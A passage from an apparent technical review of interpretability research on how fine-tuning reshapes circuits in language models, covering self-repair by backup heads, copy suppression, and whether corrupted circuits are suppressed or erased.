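The model's initial skill at a task very likely matters. In Mistral-7B, the average distance for attention was 1.64 on the three tasks that the model initially did badly and 0.98 on the three it did well. But the model also improved more on the tasks it did badly, and larger effects raise the distance even if nothing moves to other components. The arithmetic experiments allow a better comparison because they use the same model and the same operations, yet initial accuracy on addition and subtraction is 47% for numbers up to 100 and 10% for numbers up to 500. If low initial skill causes reorganisation, the circuit should change more for the larger numbers. Wang, Hu and colleagues traced circuits for all five ranges but did not relate the amount of change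 to the starting accuracy.

Model size is a weaker explanation. Wang, Hu and colleagues repeated the addition and subtraction experiment with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B and found more change in larger models, with the most in OPT-6.7B. But the three models also differ in other ways, such as OPT-6.7B having a different developer from the other two. Llama-7B is larger than all three, yet its original heads still accounted for most of its performance after fine-tuning.

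The measured change in a circuit depends partly on the discovery method. On arithmetic in Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues got a Circuit Distance of 1.27 with EAP, 1.42 with ACDC and 1.55 with EdgePruning. On gendered pronouns the range was wider, from 3.27 to 4.66. The method also determined which weights they trained in these runs, so the differences are not purely due to measurement. Researchers who use automatic discovery do not always find reorganisation. Chhabra and colleagues used EAP-IG for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and still found that the existing parts had become stronger.

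The choice of measure probably explains more of the disagreement than the discovery method does. Chhabra and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues tested whether the original heads could still perform the task, while the other three studies in the table measured how much the circuit's parts or their effects had changed. A circuit's parts can change considerably even when the original heads still perform the task well. After Goat-7B's arithmetic training, its entity-tracking circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.28 with the original circuit from Llama-7B, yet the original heads alone gave 89% of the full model's accuracy. For Pythia's arithmetic, only the amount of change is known, because Wang, Hu and colleagues did not run the original 5% of edges in the fine-tuned model. Those edges might still produce most of the correct answers or almost none.

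## Self-repair before and after fine-tuning

Most of the measurements so far depend on ablation, which understates a head's importance if later parts of the model compensate for its loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it is strong in the IOI circuit. The three name movers in GPT-2 small normally copy the answer, but when Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

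Fine-tuning may change how well a model compensates for an ablated head. If it does, the effects of ablating the same head before and after fine-tuning are not directly comparable. A head could seem less important after fine-tuning only because other heads have become better at replacing it.

### Measuring self-repair

If nothing compensated for a missing head, and no later part relied on it, ablating it would lower the logit difference by exactly its direct effect. Chhabra and colleagues treat any departure from this as self-repair:

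change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect) + self-repair

If a hypothetical head has a direct effect of 2.0 on the logit difference, ablating it would lower the logit difference by 2.0 without compensation. If the logit difference falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has repaired the other 1.5.

The formula is approximate because it assumes that the output that replaces the head's has no direct effect. If that output still contributed 0.3 toward the right name, the ablation would remove only 1.7, and the true repair would be 1.2.

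Self-repair is also a net figure, because some later heads may depend on the ablated head's output. Ablation would make those heads less effective, which would offset part of the repair. The signs reverse for a negative name mover. If its direct effect is −1.0 and ablating it raises the logit difference by only 0.4, the self-repair is −0.6.

The formula comes from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), which applied it to the logit of the correct next token in ordinary text. In models from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction. For head L20H14 in Pythia-410M,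 the size of the direct effect on a token's logit barely predicted how much ablation would lower that logit.

### How later parts compensate

In IOI, the **backup name movers** account for much of the self-repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the backups' combined direct effect rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, they then froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This drop is only about half of the backups' gain, perhaps because other parts of the model compensated for the frozen backups.

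Rushing and Nanda suggest that models have backups because each layer improves on a running guess at the answer, and several heads in different layers can do the same job. In their account, the earliest of these heads does the job and leaves a signal that it is done. If researchers ablate that head, the signal is missing, so a later head does the job instead. Two observations are consistent with this idea: the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and they start copying in IOI when researchers give them the input that the name movers normally read.

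**Copy suppression** compensates in a different way. McDougall and colleagues showed that the negative name mover L10H7 lowers the logit of a name that earlier layers already predict. Without the name movers, that prediction is weaker, so the head subtracts less. If it normally lowers the logit difference by 1.0 and now lowers it by 0.3, the logit difference recovers by 0.7, although no head has started copying.

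Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both effects in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Ablating the ten heads that contribute most to copying the name triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression and 0.51 from larger contributions by other heads and MLPs.

The remaining 0.14 came from the **final normalisation**. If ablating a head makes the final vector smaller, the normalisation magnifies everything that is left. Let S be the vector's size before the ablation and S′ its size afterwards. For a head in the last layer with nothing else responding, the derivation by Rushing and Nanda simplifies to

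self-repair from rescaling = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit difference − direct effect)

With a ratio of 1.02 and a remaining logit difference of 2.0, the rescaling restores 0.04. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for L11H2 in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. The choice of ablation can therefore change the amount of self-repair.

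Across models, rescaling is estimated to restore about 30% of a head's direct effect, with the figure for each token capped between 0 and 100%. The paper's discussion section instead gives this as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

MLP neurons can also counteract a head's effect and stop when the head is ablated, which Rushing and Nanda call **anti-erasure**. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can have a large effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron in a layer of 11,008 offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons that compensate differ from text to text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than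 16% of the tokens. A fixed list of repairing neurons, comparable to the list of backup heads, would therefore miss much of this compensation.

### L9H9 during training on IOI

Only one study has directly measured self-repair during fine-tuning. In an appendix, Chhabra and colleagues applied the formula to the name mover L9H9 while fine-tuning GPT-2 small on ordinary IOI sentences. Self-repair rose roughly linearly with training time until an abrupt change that they call a phase shift. They conclude that fine-tuning improves the model's ability to self-repair, and suggest that dropout and circuit amplification increase the number of backup name movers. In the workshop version, they call these results initial investigations and leave a fuller analysis to future work.

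Dropout is a plausible cause of stronger backups. It randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, so the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. With GPT-2's default settings, it removes a tenth of the attention weights at each step. If Chhabra and colleagues kept these settings, L9H9 lost its connection to the right name about one time in ten, and training would have favoured heads that could compensate.

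But self-repair doesn't require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, and later layers compensated. Dropout could still strengthen self-repair in GPT-2 small. Fine-tuning one copy with dropout and another without it, with everything else equal, would show whether it does, but Chhabra and colleagues report no such comparison.

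A more basic problem is that self-repair can grow just because the head's direct effect grows. L9H9 wrote much more strongly after fine-tuning, so ablating it left later components with more to compensate for. The invented figures below show how the absolute amount of self-repair can mislead.

| | Direct effect | Loss after ablation | Self-repair | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
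| After, equally good compensation | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| After, worse compensation | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50% |

In the last row, self-repair has doubled although the model now makes up for a smaller part of the loss.

The same explanation could apply to the shape of the curve. GPT-2 small's logit difference rose by about 2.8 in the first epoch of IOI training and by 2.6 in each of the next two, but by less than 0.6 per epoch between epochs 3 and 10. If L9H9's direct effect followed the same pattern and the model always repaired the same share of it, self-repair would rise in a nearly straight line and then slow abruptly. Whether this explains the phase shift depends on when the shift occurred and how L9H9's direct effect changed at that point.

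The final normalisation can also increase the measured self-repair after fine-tuning. If training raises the logit difference that remains without L9H9 from 2 to 20, rescaling by a factor of 1.02 restores 0.4 instead of 0.04, even though no head or neuron has become better at compensating.

Self-repair measured in one head cannot represent the whole circuit, because Rushing and Nanda found large differences in self-repair between heads in the same layer. A curve from a single training run also does not show how much the result would differ in another run.

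### Repair as a share of the loss

Dividing self-repair by the direct effect gives a fairer comparison:

share repaired = self-repair / direct effect

The averaging needs care because the ratio becomes extreme when a direct effect is close to zero. Suppose a head has direct effects of 2.0 and 0.01 on two sentences, with self-repair of 1.5 and 0.3. The shares are 75% and 3,000%, which average more than 1,500%. Rushing and Nanda had this problem on ordinary text, so they capped the percentages. Gupta and colleagues avoid it by averaging the self-repair and the direct effects before dividing, which gives 1.8/2.01, or about 90%, in this example.

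The share of a lost direct effect that self-repair restores varies greatly between models. Gupta and colleagues ablated copying heads in six Pythia models and compared the repair when each model had lost 0.5 logits of direct effect. Pythia-410M repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B repaired only about 0.12. Much of the difference comes from copy suppression, which lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the intact 12B model, so the larger model had much less suppression to release.

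Copy suppression also changes during pretraining. In four of the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that it broadly rose and fell with how much more strongly the middle layers favored the right name than the final output did. Since the negative name movers in GPT-2 small grew stronger during IOI training, the fine-tuned model also has more suppression to release. The share repaired will increase only if this suppression grows faster than the name movers' direct effects.

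A before-and-after study could split the repair in the same way as Gupta and colleagues:

self-repair = weaker copy suppression + change in all other heads and MLPs + rescaling

Dividing each term by L9H9's direct effect would then give that term's share. If Chhabra and colleagues are right about the backup heads, the middle term's share should rise, mostly because of those heads. If fine-tuning only amplified the whole circuit, all three shares should stay about the same.

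The comparison should also use losses of equal size, because compensation may not grow in proportion to the damage. Removing a name mover with a direct effect of 6.0 does more damage than removing one with a direct effect of 2.0. Gupta and colleagues matched the damage across models partly by scaling down a head's output instead of removing it. The same method would work for L9H9 in the fine-tuned model. A researcher could weaken the head until it loses only as much direct effect as it had in total in the original model.

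Compensation can also hide damage that doesn't come from ablation. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten copying heads in Pythia-410M at a deliberately crude 4-bit precision. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Fine-tuning on unrelated data could likewise damage the name movers with little visible effect on IOI performance.

### Promoted heads and the remaining reserve

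Amplification could also reduce the share of the damage that is repaired. A head that already copies strongly, as L10H10 does after IOI training, may be unable to copy much more when another head is ablated.

Suppose L10H10's direct effect can be at most 2.0. Before fine-tuning, its direct effect was 0.4, so it could add 1.6 if the name movers were removed. After fine-tuning, its direct effect was 1.8, so it could add only 0.2. One reason for such a limit is that a head's attention weights add up to 1. A backup head that gives "Rebecca" 30% of its attention can triple its contribution by attending more to that name, but one that already gives it 90% can barely increase its contribution this way. However, fine-tuning can also raise the limit by strengthening the OV matrix, so the amount a head can add does not necessarily shrink.

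One can test whether L10H10 still acts as a backup by removing the name movers before and after fine-tuning and comparing how much its contribution rises. This would also show how much more it can contribute when they are missing. The result could depend on whether one name mover is removed or all of them. A fine-tuned model with more active name movers may depend less on any single one, but have fewer backup heads left if all the name movers are removed.

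### Finding the backups by removing the name movers

To test whether fine-tuning creates more backups, researchers need a reliable way to find them. Ablating one head at a time works badly because, in the intact model, a backup looks much like a head unrelated to the task.

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, compares each head's effect in two conditions:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
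2. Remove the three name movers, ablate the head as well, and measure how much further the output changes.
3. Subtract the first effect from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

Heads that matter equally in both conditions score zero, however important they are. A backup scores high because it has an effect only when the name movers are gone. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues tested how well several methods ranked the eight documented backup name movers above the other 133 candidates. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133, so guessing would give 0.5.

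| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating one head at a time without the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The method depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues also tried sets of three other heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets because removing them did about as much damage as removing the name movers. The average AUC with these sets was about 0.40. The final normalisation does not explain the result either, since holding it fixed raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983.

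The test favours methods of this type, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. A score close to their original criterion, the change in a head's direct effect on the two names, does even better, at 0.971. Freezing heads at their normal outputs gives stronger evidence. After the name movers were removed, freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranks highest lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups. Some heads outside the documented list therefore probably take part in the repair.

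Gong and colleagues kept the weights of all their models fixed, so nobody has yet used the method to track a circuit during fine-tuning. Repeating it at each stage of IOI training would show whether the number of backups grows, which the L9H9 curve cannot show. The choice of heads to remove would matter, because L10H10 acts like a name mover after 3 epochs. Removing only the original three name movers would show how the whole model responds to their loss, and removing L10H10 as well would show how much backup remains for the enlarged group.

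The standard score would also need a change, because it weights logit changes by the intact model's output probabilities. If only two names were possible and the right one had probability p, a change of d in the logit difference would count as

effect = p · (1 − p) · d²

At the original odds of about 35 to 1, p · (1 − p) is 0.027. After 3 epochs, the odds are about 105,000 to 1 and p · (1 − p) is roughly 0.00001. The same change in logits would therefore get almost 3,000 times less weight, and the backups would seem to disappear as the circuit grew stronger. Gong and colleagues also tried the method with an unweighted measure of the change in logits, which reached an AUC of 0.905. This measure is better for comparisons across training, though its scores still need to be divided by the square of the name movers' direct effect.

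### Compensation that is there before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts already respond to the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation exposes this response rather than switching on dormant parts. Their evidence is that a head's contribution changes linearly, with slope γ, as the strength λ of the name movers' signal changes. For the copy suppression head L10H7, γ is −0.886, so its contribution rises by 0.886 when λ falls from 1 to 0. The backup head L11H2 has the next steepest slope, at −0.127. L10H10 hardly responds, with a slope of −0.018.

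The backups respond little here, although their contribution tripled in the experiments by Gong and colleagues. Two differences between the interventions might explain this. Ahmad and colleagues changed only L9H6 and L9H9, leaving the third name mover, L10H0, free to respond. Their intervention also leaves some of the signal in place. At λ = 0, each of the two heads writes the average of its outputs on two prompts with the names exchanged, so it still promotes both names equally. A backup that responds only when no name has been copied might therefore stay inactive. If so, some of the compensation that follows a full deletion would not appear on Ahmad and colleagues' scale.

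The evidence for a straight line is good but limited. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line in GPT-2 small at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was only 0.23 standard errors, but any smooth curve through nearby points might do as well. In their four larger models, interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the values in between better than the fitted line did. L11H10 did not fit the line until they controlled L10H7 together with the name movers, so it apparently responds to the name movers largely through L10H7.

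If compensation is already present in the intact model, the L9H9 measurement needs several signal strengths at each stage of training instead of a single ablation. A given ablation does not correspond to a fixed strength anyway. When the inserted value is v, Ahmad and colleagues calculate the strength as

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint between the head's activations on the two paired prompts and Δ is the difference between them. In the original GPT-2 small, mean ablation gives a median λ of about zero for both L9H6 and L9H9. But the value falls outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8% of the prompt pairs with L9H9, and for 40% with L9H6. Fine-tuning changes m, Δ and the average activation, so the same procedure may remove a different amount of signal afterwards.

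The slopes need the same correction as self-repair. Because λ = 1 is each model's own normal signal, a stronger signal steepens the slopes even if the later heads respond to it as before. Dividing the slope by the name movers' direct effect removes this difference. If the result stays constant during training, fine-tuning has strengthened the signal but not the model's tendency to compensate for its loss.

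Measuring at several strengths could also help explain the abrupt shift. If the response is a straight line at every stage of training and only its slope jumps between two stages, then training changed how strongly the later heads respond to the name movers. A response that stays flat until most of the signal is gone and then rises steeply would instead point to a true backup, which compensates only after a large enough loss.

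## Return of a circuit after it has been disrupted

Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, without any training. A model can also recover from damage through further training. Chhabra and colleagues tested this by retraining their corrupted copies of GPT-2 small on ordinary IOI sentences. They call this recovery neuroplasticity, a term taken from *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), where it means a network's ability to regain a concept after losing the neurons that represented it. Chhabra and colleagues extended it to the relearning of corrupted mechanisms. In both uses, the term means only that the model recovered, whether the old mechanism had survived or the model had to learn it again.

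### Retraining on clean sentences

Chhabra and colleagues retrained the copy that had learned to end sentences with random names (Name Moving) and the copy that had learned to answer with the subject (Subject Duplication). They used the same 6,360 clean sentences and learning rate as in the amplification experiments. In the runs whose length they give, clean training lasted as long as the corruption, three epochs for Name Moving and five for Subject Duplication.

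Both copies recovered after retraining. In the Name Moving copy, L9H9 copied "Rebecca" again, and more strongly than in the original GPT-2 small. The circuits that Chhabra and colleagues traced in the retrained models resembled the original circuit with some added heads and had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%. The added heads may not be a result of the corruption, because clean training also adds heads to an uncorrupted model.

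The greater-than task gave the same result. In the model trained on backward spans of years, three epochs of clean training raised the score from −97% to 94%. The circuit alone achieved 88% of the full model's score. Both figures almost match those of the copy trained only on clean data. L9H1, which had dropped out of the corrupted circuit, returned and attended to the starting year, and the layer 9 MLP again favoured later years.

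### The argument for suppression

In the workshop version, Chhabra and colleagues write that the model retrieves its mechanisms after very few epochs "no matter the extent of corruption". They take this as a sign of inertia in pretrained models. The argument that the corruption suppressed the circuit without erasing it needs four premises:

1. The corruption left much of the circuit intact.
2. Clean training restored the behaviour quickly.
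3. The restored circuit uses largely the same heads in the same roles.
4. If the corruption had erased the mechanism, clean training would have taken longer or produced a different circuit.

The first premise is well supported for Name Moving, where the previous token and induction heads still worked. It has less support for Subject Duplication, where the S-inhibition heads had almost no effect on the output. The evidence for the second and third premises is reasonable, although Chhabra and colleagues give no logit differences for the retrained models and show only L9H9 in detail. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which they did not test.

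The paper's own results cast doubt on the claim about speed. GPT-2 small learned to answer with the subject, a new behaviour for it, within five epochs. In the greater-than task, it learned the reversed rule in three epochs and unlearned it in another three. If a model can learn a new behaviour this fast, an equally fast recovery is not evidence that the old one had survived. The recovery may have been much faster, perhaps within the first hundred updates, but that can't be determined from a score taken at the end of training.

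The same heads could also return because clean training would build a similar circuit from any starting point near the original model. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so 3,180 updates at 10⁻⁵ can move a weight by about 0.03 at most, which keeps the corrupted models close to the original. If L9H9 can still copy words in general, it may be the easiest head to train to copy names, even if it retains nothing specific to IOI.

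Models that start from more distant weights form different circuits. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models trained from other random weights, and those models do IOI with different sets of decisive heads. The task therefore doesn't determine which heads are decisive, so the retrained models must have inherited something from the original. That could be a general ability to copy, the whole circuit with one step blocked, or something in between. For example, the corruption might have erased the S-inhibition heads' preference for the second "Mark" but only suppressed part of the circuit, leaving the detection of repeated names intact.

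### The wrapper hypothesis

The idea that fine-tuning mostly hides old abilities predates the IOI experiments. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested it in small models whose abilities could be controlled. Some of the models were built with Tracr, a library that translates a program directly into the weights of a transformer. The others had about 3 million parameters and learned from strings generated by a synthetic grammar. Each string began with an instruction, such as which letter to count.

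In the main experiment, the model could already count the letter "a", and Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the training sets, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could then get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one:

new answer = g(old answer), where g adds one

Jain and colleagues call g a **wrapper**, a small change on top of an ability that is still intact. Judging by its outputs, the model seems to have forgotten how to count "a", so they used three main tests to find out whether it had.

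**Pruning** deletes parts of the fine-tuned model without training it. To choose the parts, they computed the gradient of the loss on the old task. Setting a weight w to zero changes that loss by approximately

change in loss ≈ −w · (gradient of the loss with respect to w)

so they deleted the neurons for which the product of weights and gradients was largest. In models fine-tuned with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring back the counting of "a", while accuracy on "b" fell. This is the strongest of the three tests. The deletions were chosen with the help of the right answers, but a handful of deletions can hardly teach a model to count, so the ability must still have been there. The same test on the corrupted copies of GPT-2 small would be cheap, and Chhabra and colleagues do not report one.

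Probing applies a linear probe to each layer's output. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probe could still recover the number of "a"s, though this does not show that the model could still use that count. Probe accuracy dropped when the learning rate was higher and the model had rarely counted "b" in pretraining, so fine-tuning did more damage in those cases.

**Reverse fine-tuning** retrains the model on the old task. Chhabra and colleagues later did this too, but Jain and colleagues included a control that had learned to count only "b". The control needed 4,500 updates to count "a" perfectly, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Models that had previously learned to count "a" needed 100 to 1,000 updates if their pretraining had also often included counting "b", and about 3,000 if it had not. Saying that an ability "survived" can therefore mean that relearning it takes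 far fewer updates, or only a third fewer.

In a variant similar to the Subject Duplication experiment, Jain and colleagues trained the model to give the number of "b"s when the instruction asked for "a". It relearned the right answer about as fast as the other fine-tuned models and faster than the controls. This makes suppression more plausible for IOI too, though counting letters in a tiny model is very different from performing IOI in GPT-2 small.

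A more realistic experiment used a 91-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. Fine-tuning trained it to stop writing plot twists, in one version by pairing the instruction to include a twist with stories that had none. The control model had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. The experiment then trained both models on stories with twists and measured how many of their generated stories contained one.

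| Updates on stories with twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had learned twists, then trained to leave them out | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Had never seen twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models started at 12%, so the first model's early lead must come from something it had retained. The control had caught up by 3,000 updates, so measuring only at the end, as in the IOI experiments, would have missed the surviving ability.

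### Concepts that return in other neurons

Lo and colleagues deleted parts of the network instead of training it on wrong answers. They fine-tuned three models to recognise names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the model on the same task again. The models were DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. (The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but its results cover 12 layers, which is the small version.)

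DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the pruning and recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining. The neurons that responded most to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, and after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. In GPT-2, they were spread fairly evenly across the layers after retraining. Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to related concepts. One neuron in DistilBERT at first responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and later also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues warn that the exact relationship between a neuron's old and new concepts is unclear.

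A control experiment deleted the same number of neurons at random. In DistilGPT2, this random pruning lowered the F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, while pruning the supposed concept neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. The concept neurons therefore mattered less than average in that model, and it may have recovered faster after losing them only because it was less damaged.

This design can show that a network can do a job with other parts, but not that the old mechanism was still there. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model could have learned the concept from scratch. Half of the neurons also remained, and some of them may have carried the concept all along. In the IOI experiments, nobody removed anything, and the same heads came back. Chhabra and colleagues use the same word for both results, although they are nearly opposite in where the function returned.

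### Suppression first, erasure later

More recent work suggests that whether a disrupted circuit returns depends on how long the disruptive training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned the models on data that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions, but when one appeared in the context, they still treated it as equivalent to the others and predicted the next token correctly. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more updates.

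Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how weights move. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in one direction, the weight travels a distance proportional to η·t after t updates at learning rate η. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the distance grows only as η·√t. A given change therefore takes a number of updates proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. When they varied the learning rate, the number of updates needed to suppress the behaviour scaled as 1/η, while the number needed to erase the underlying representation scaled as 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes ten times as many updates and erasure a hundred times as many. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that old abilities survive better at small learning rates.

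The pattern also appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped producing French well before 100 updates. For a while, the model recovered French immediately when the training data included it again. Once its internal representations had begun to degrade, it relearned French much less readily.

If GPT-2 small behaves the same way, "no matter the extent of corruption" is too strong, and three to five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ may fall within the period when the old circuit is only suppressed. Update counts from other models are not enough to tell. Luo and colleagues also removed patterns from the data without teaching wrong answers, whereas Subject Duplication trains the model directly against the old circuit and might destroy it sooner. One could corrupt copies of GPT-2 small for 1, 5, 20 and 100 epochs and count the updates on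 clean data each needs to recover. A sharp rise in that count would suggest that beyond some point the model has to rebuild the circuit.

### The missing controls

The IOI experiments did not measure how quickly a corrupted model relearns the task. One way to do so would be to train a corrupted copy and the original GPT-2 small on the same clean sentences, scoring both about every ten updates. If the copy caught up within a few dozen updates, the corruption must have been shallow.

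The comparison also needs a model that never had the circuit. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on German, switched them to French until their German was no better than guessing from context, and then taught them German again. To reach 70% accuracy, these models needed about 86 updates for every 100 needed by a model trained only on French, while models that had started with English instead of German needed about 98. The early German had left a trace, mostly in the lowest layers, since exchanging those layers with the French-only model's shrank the advantage most. But most of the relearning speed did not come from having known German, and without the controls all of it might have been mistaken for memory of German.

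Such a control is hard to find for IOI because every released copy of GPT-2 small already has the circuit. Researchers could reset the 26 heads to random weights, but that would also remove whatever else these heads do. Pretraining a new copy on text without passages that require the model to avoid a repeated name would give a cleaner control, but it would take more compute. Using early checkpoints of Pythia, from before its IOI circuit forms, would take less compute, but Pythia is a different model.

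Finally, training on clean IOI sentences teaches the behaviour whose survival is in question. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) avoids this problem in tests of methods for erasing knowledge from language models. After the erasure, the model trains on paragraphs about the erased subject that leave out the answers to the test questions. If it can then answer them again, the knowledge was suppressed, not erased.

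Failure to recover in such a test is weaker evidence than recovery. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model edited to hide a memorised secret produced it again after one to three updates on the secret itself. Fifty updates on background text did not bring it back, and its probability stayed below 0.3%. Yet a probe could still detect the secret perfectly, so predicting the background text may not have required the information that remained in the model. The one to three updates are also hard to interpret without knowing how many a model with no memory of the secret would need.

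The Duplication sentences are already a suitable dataset for IOI. Training the Name Moving model on them should make it copy names again without teaching it which name to avoid. If it then copied "Rebecca" more often than "Mark" on ordinary prompts, the heads that detect and inhibit the repeated name must have survived the corruption. If it copied both names equally often, those heads were probably lost, or at least no longer affected the name movers.

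## Whether the starting circuit predicts what training changes

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens an existing circuit, as it seems to do for IOI in GPT-2 small, then tracing the circuit beforehand should show where training will change the model. Developers could then train only that circuit and freeze everything else, which might protect the model's other abilities.

The idea that the starting circuit predicts what training changes combines three questions that can have different answers: where the weights change, where the model computes the behaviour, and which weights are most useful to train. An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a head adds q · v to the logit difference, where q is how well it attends to the right word and v is how strongly it writes. If q = 2 and v = 0, the head adds nothing, so ablating it has no effect and it is not in the starting circuit.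 But raising v by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the logit difference, while raising q by 0.1 adds nothing, so v is the more useful weight to train. With very small steps of gradient descent, q would move only from 2 to about 2.24 by the time v reached 1. The head would then be in the circuit, and the behaviour would depend on q as much as on v, although v had changed about four times as much.

### Changes in attention and causal importance

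Li and colleagues compared where models change with where they compute a behaviour. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each task. For every head, they measured the change in attention by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

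change at position i = Σ_j a_ij · ln(a_ij / a′_ij)

Here a_ij is the attention weight before fine-tuning and a′_ij is the weight afterwards. If a head's weights on two words move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the change is 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19. The researchers averaged this change over positions, test examples and all the heads in a layer.

They ran EAP on the fine-tuned models to find the causally important parts. They corrupted each input by replacing the words that reveal the answer with a mask token. Depending on the task, these were the sentiment words, the answer in the passage, or the whole English sentence. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up their scores in each layer.

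Attention changed across most layers, while causal importance was concentrated in fewer. Importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (an even spread), and the attention changes scored higher in every model and task. The layers where attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to causal importance, but they base this on plots of the layers and give no correlation coefficient.

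They also applied the unembedding to the model's internal vector after each layer and found that fine-tuning had improved the resulting answers mostly in the later layers. When they directly compared the vectors from before and after training, the largest differences were in roughly the last tenth of the layers. This is partly expected, because changes from earlier layers accumulate in the residual stream.

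None of these measurements compares the weights, and a head's attention can change even if its own weights do not. Averaging over a layer can also hide a large change in a single head. If L9H9 in GPT-2 small changed by 1.2 and the other 11 heads in its layer did not change, the average for layer 9 would be 0.1. A layer in which every head changed by 0.2 would appear to have changed twice as much.

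The study also does not establish whether the starting circuit predicts these changes, because the researchers ran EAP only after fine-tuning. It does show that researchers cannot find the important layers by looking for the largest changes in attention.

### Important heads in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, 400 edges are only about 1.2% of the total, but they involve 80 to 109 of the 144 heads, depending on the dataset. To check that these edges matter, Li and colleagues replaced the edges' activations with those from the corrupted inputs and did the same for 400 random edges.

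| Task | Loss of performance, top 400 edges | Loss of performance, 400 random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Yelp reviews) | 85% | 61% |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 80% | 55% |
| Translation (KDE4) | 80% | 67% |

The selected edges clearly matter more than random ones. But patching a random 1.2% of the edges surprisingly reduces performance by more than half, which makes the selected set look less special.

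Li and colleagues also compared the important heads with induction heads, which they identified by their attention on random sequences that occur twice in a row. They found 24 to 26 induction heads in the fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small. The Jaccard index between the two sets of heads ranged from 2.0% on SST-2, a set of film reviews, to 16.7% on CoQA, a set of questions about a passage. They suggest that question answering may use induction heads more because the model has to find the answer in the text.

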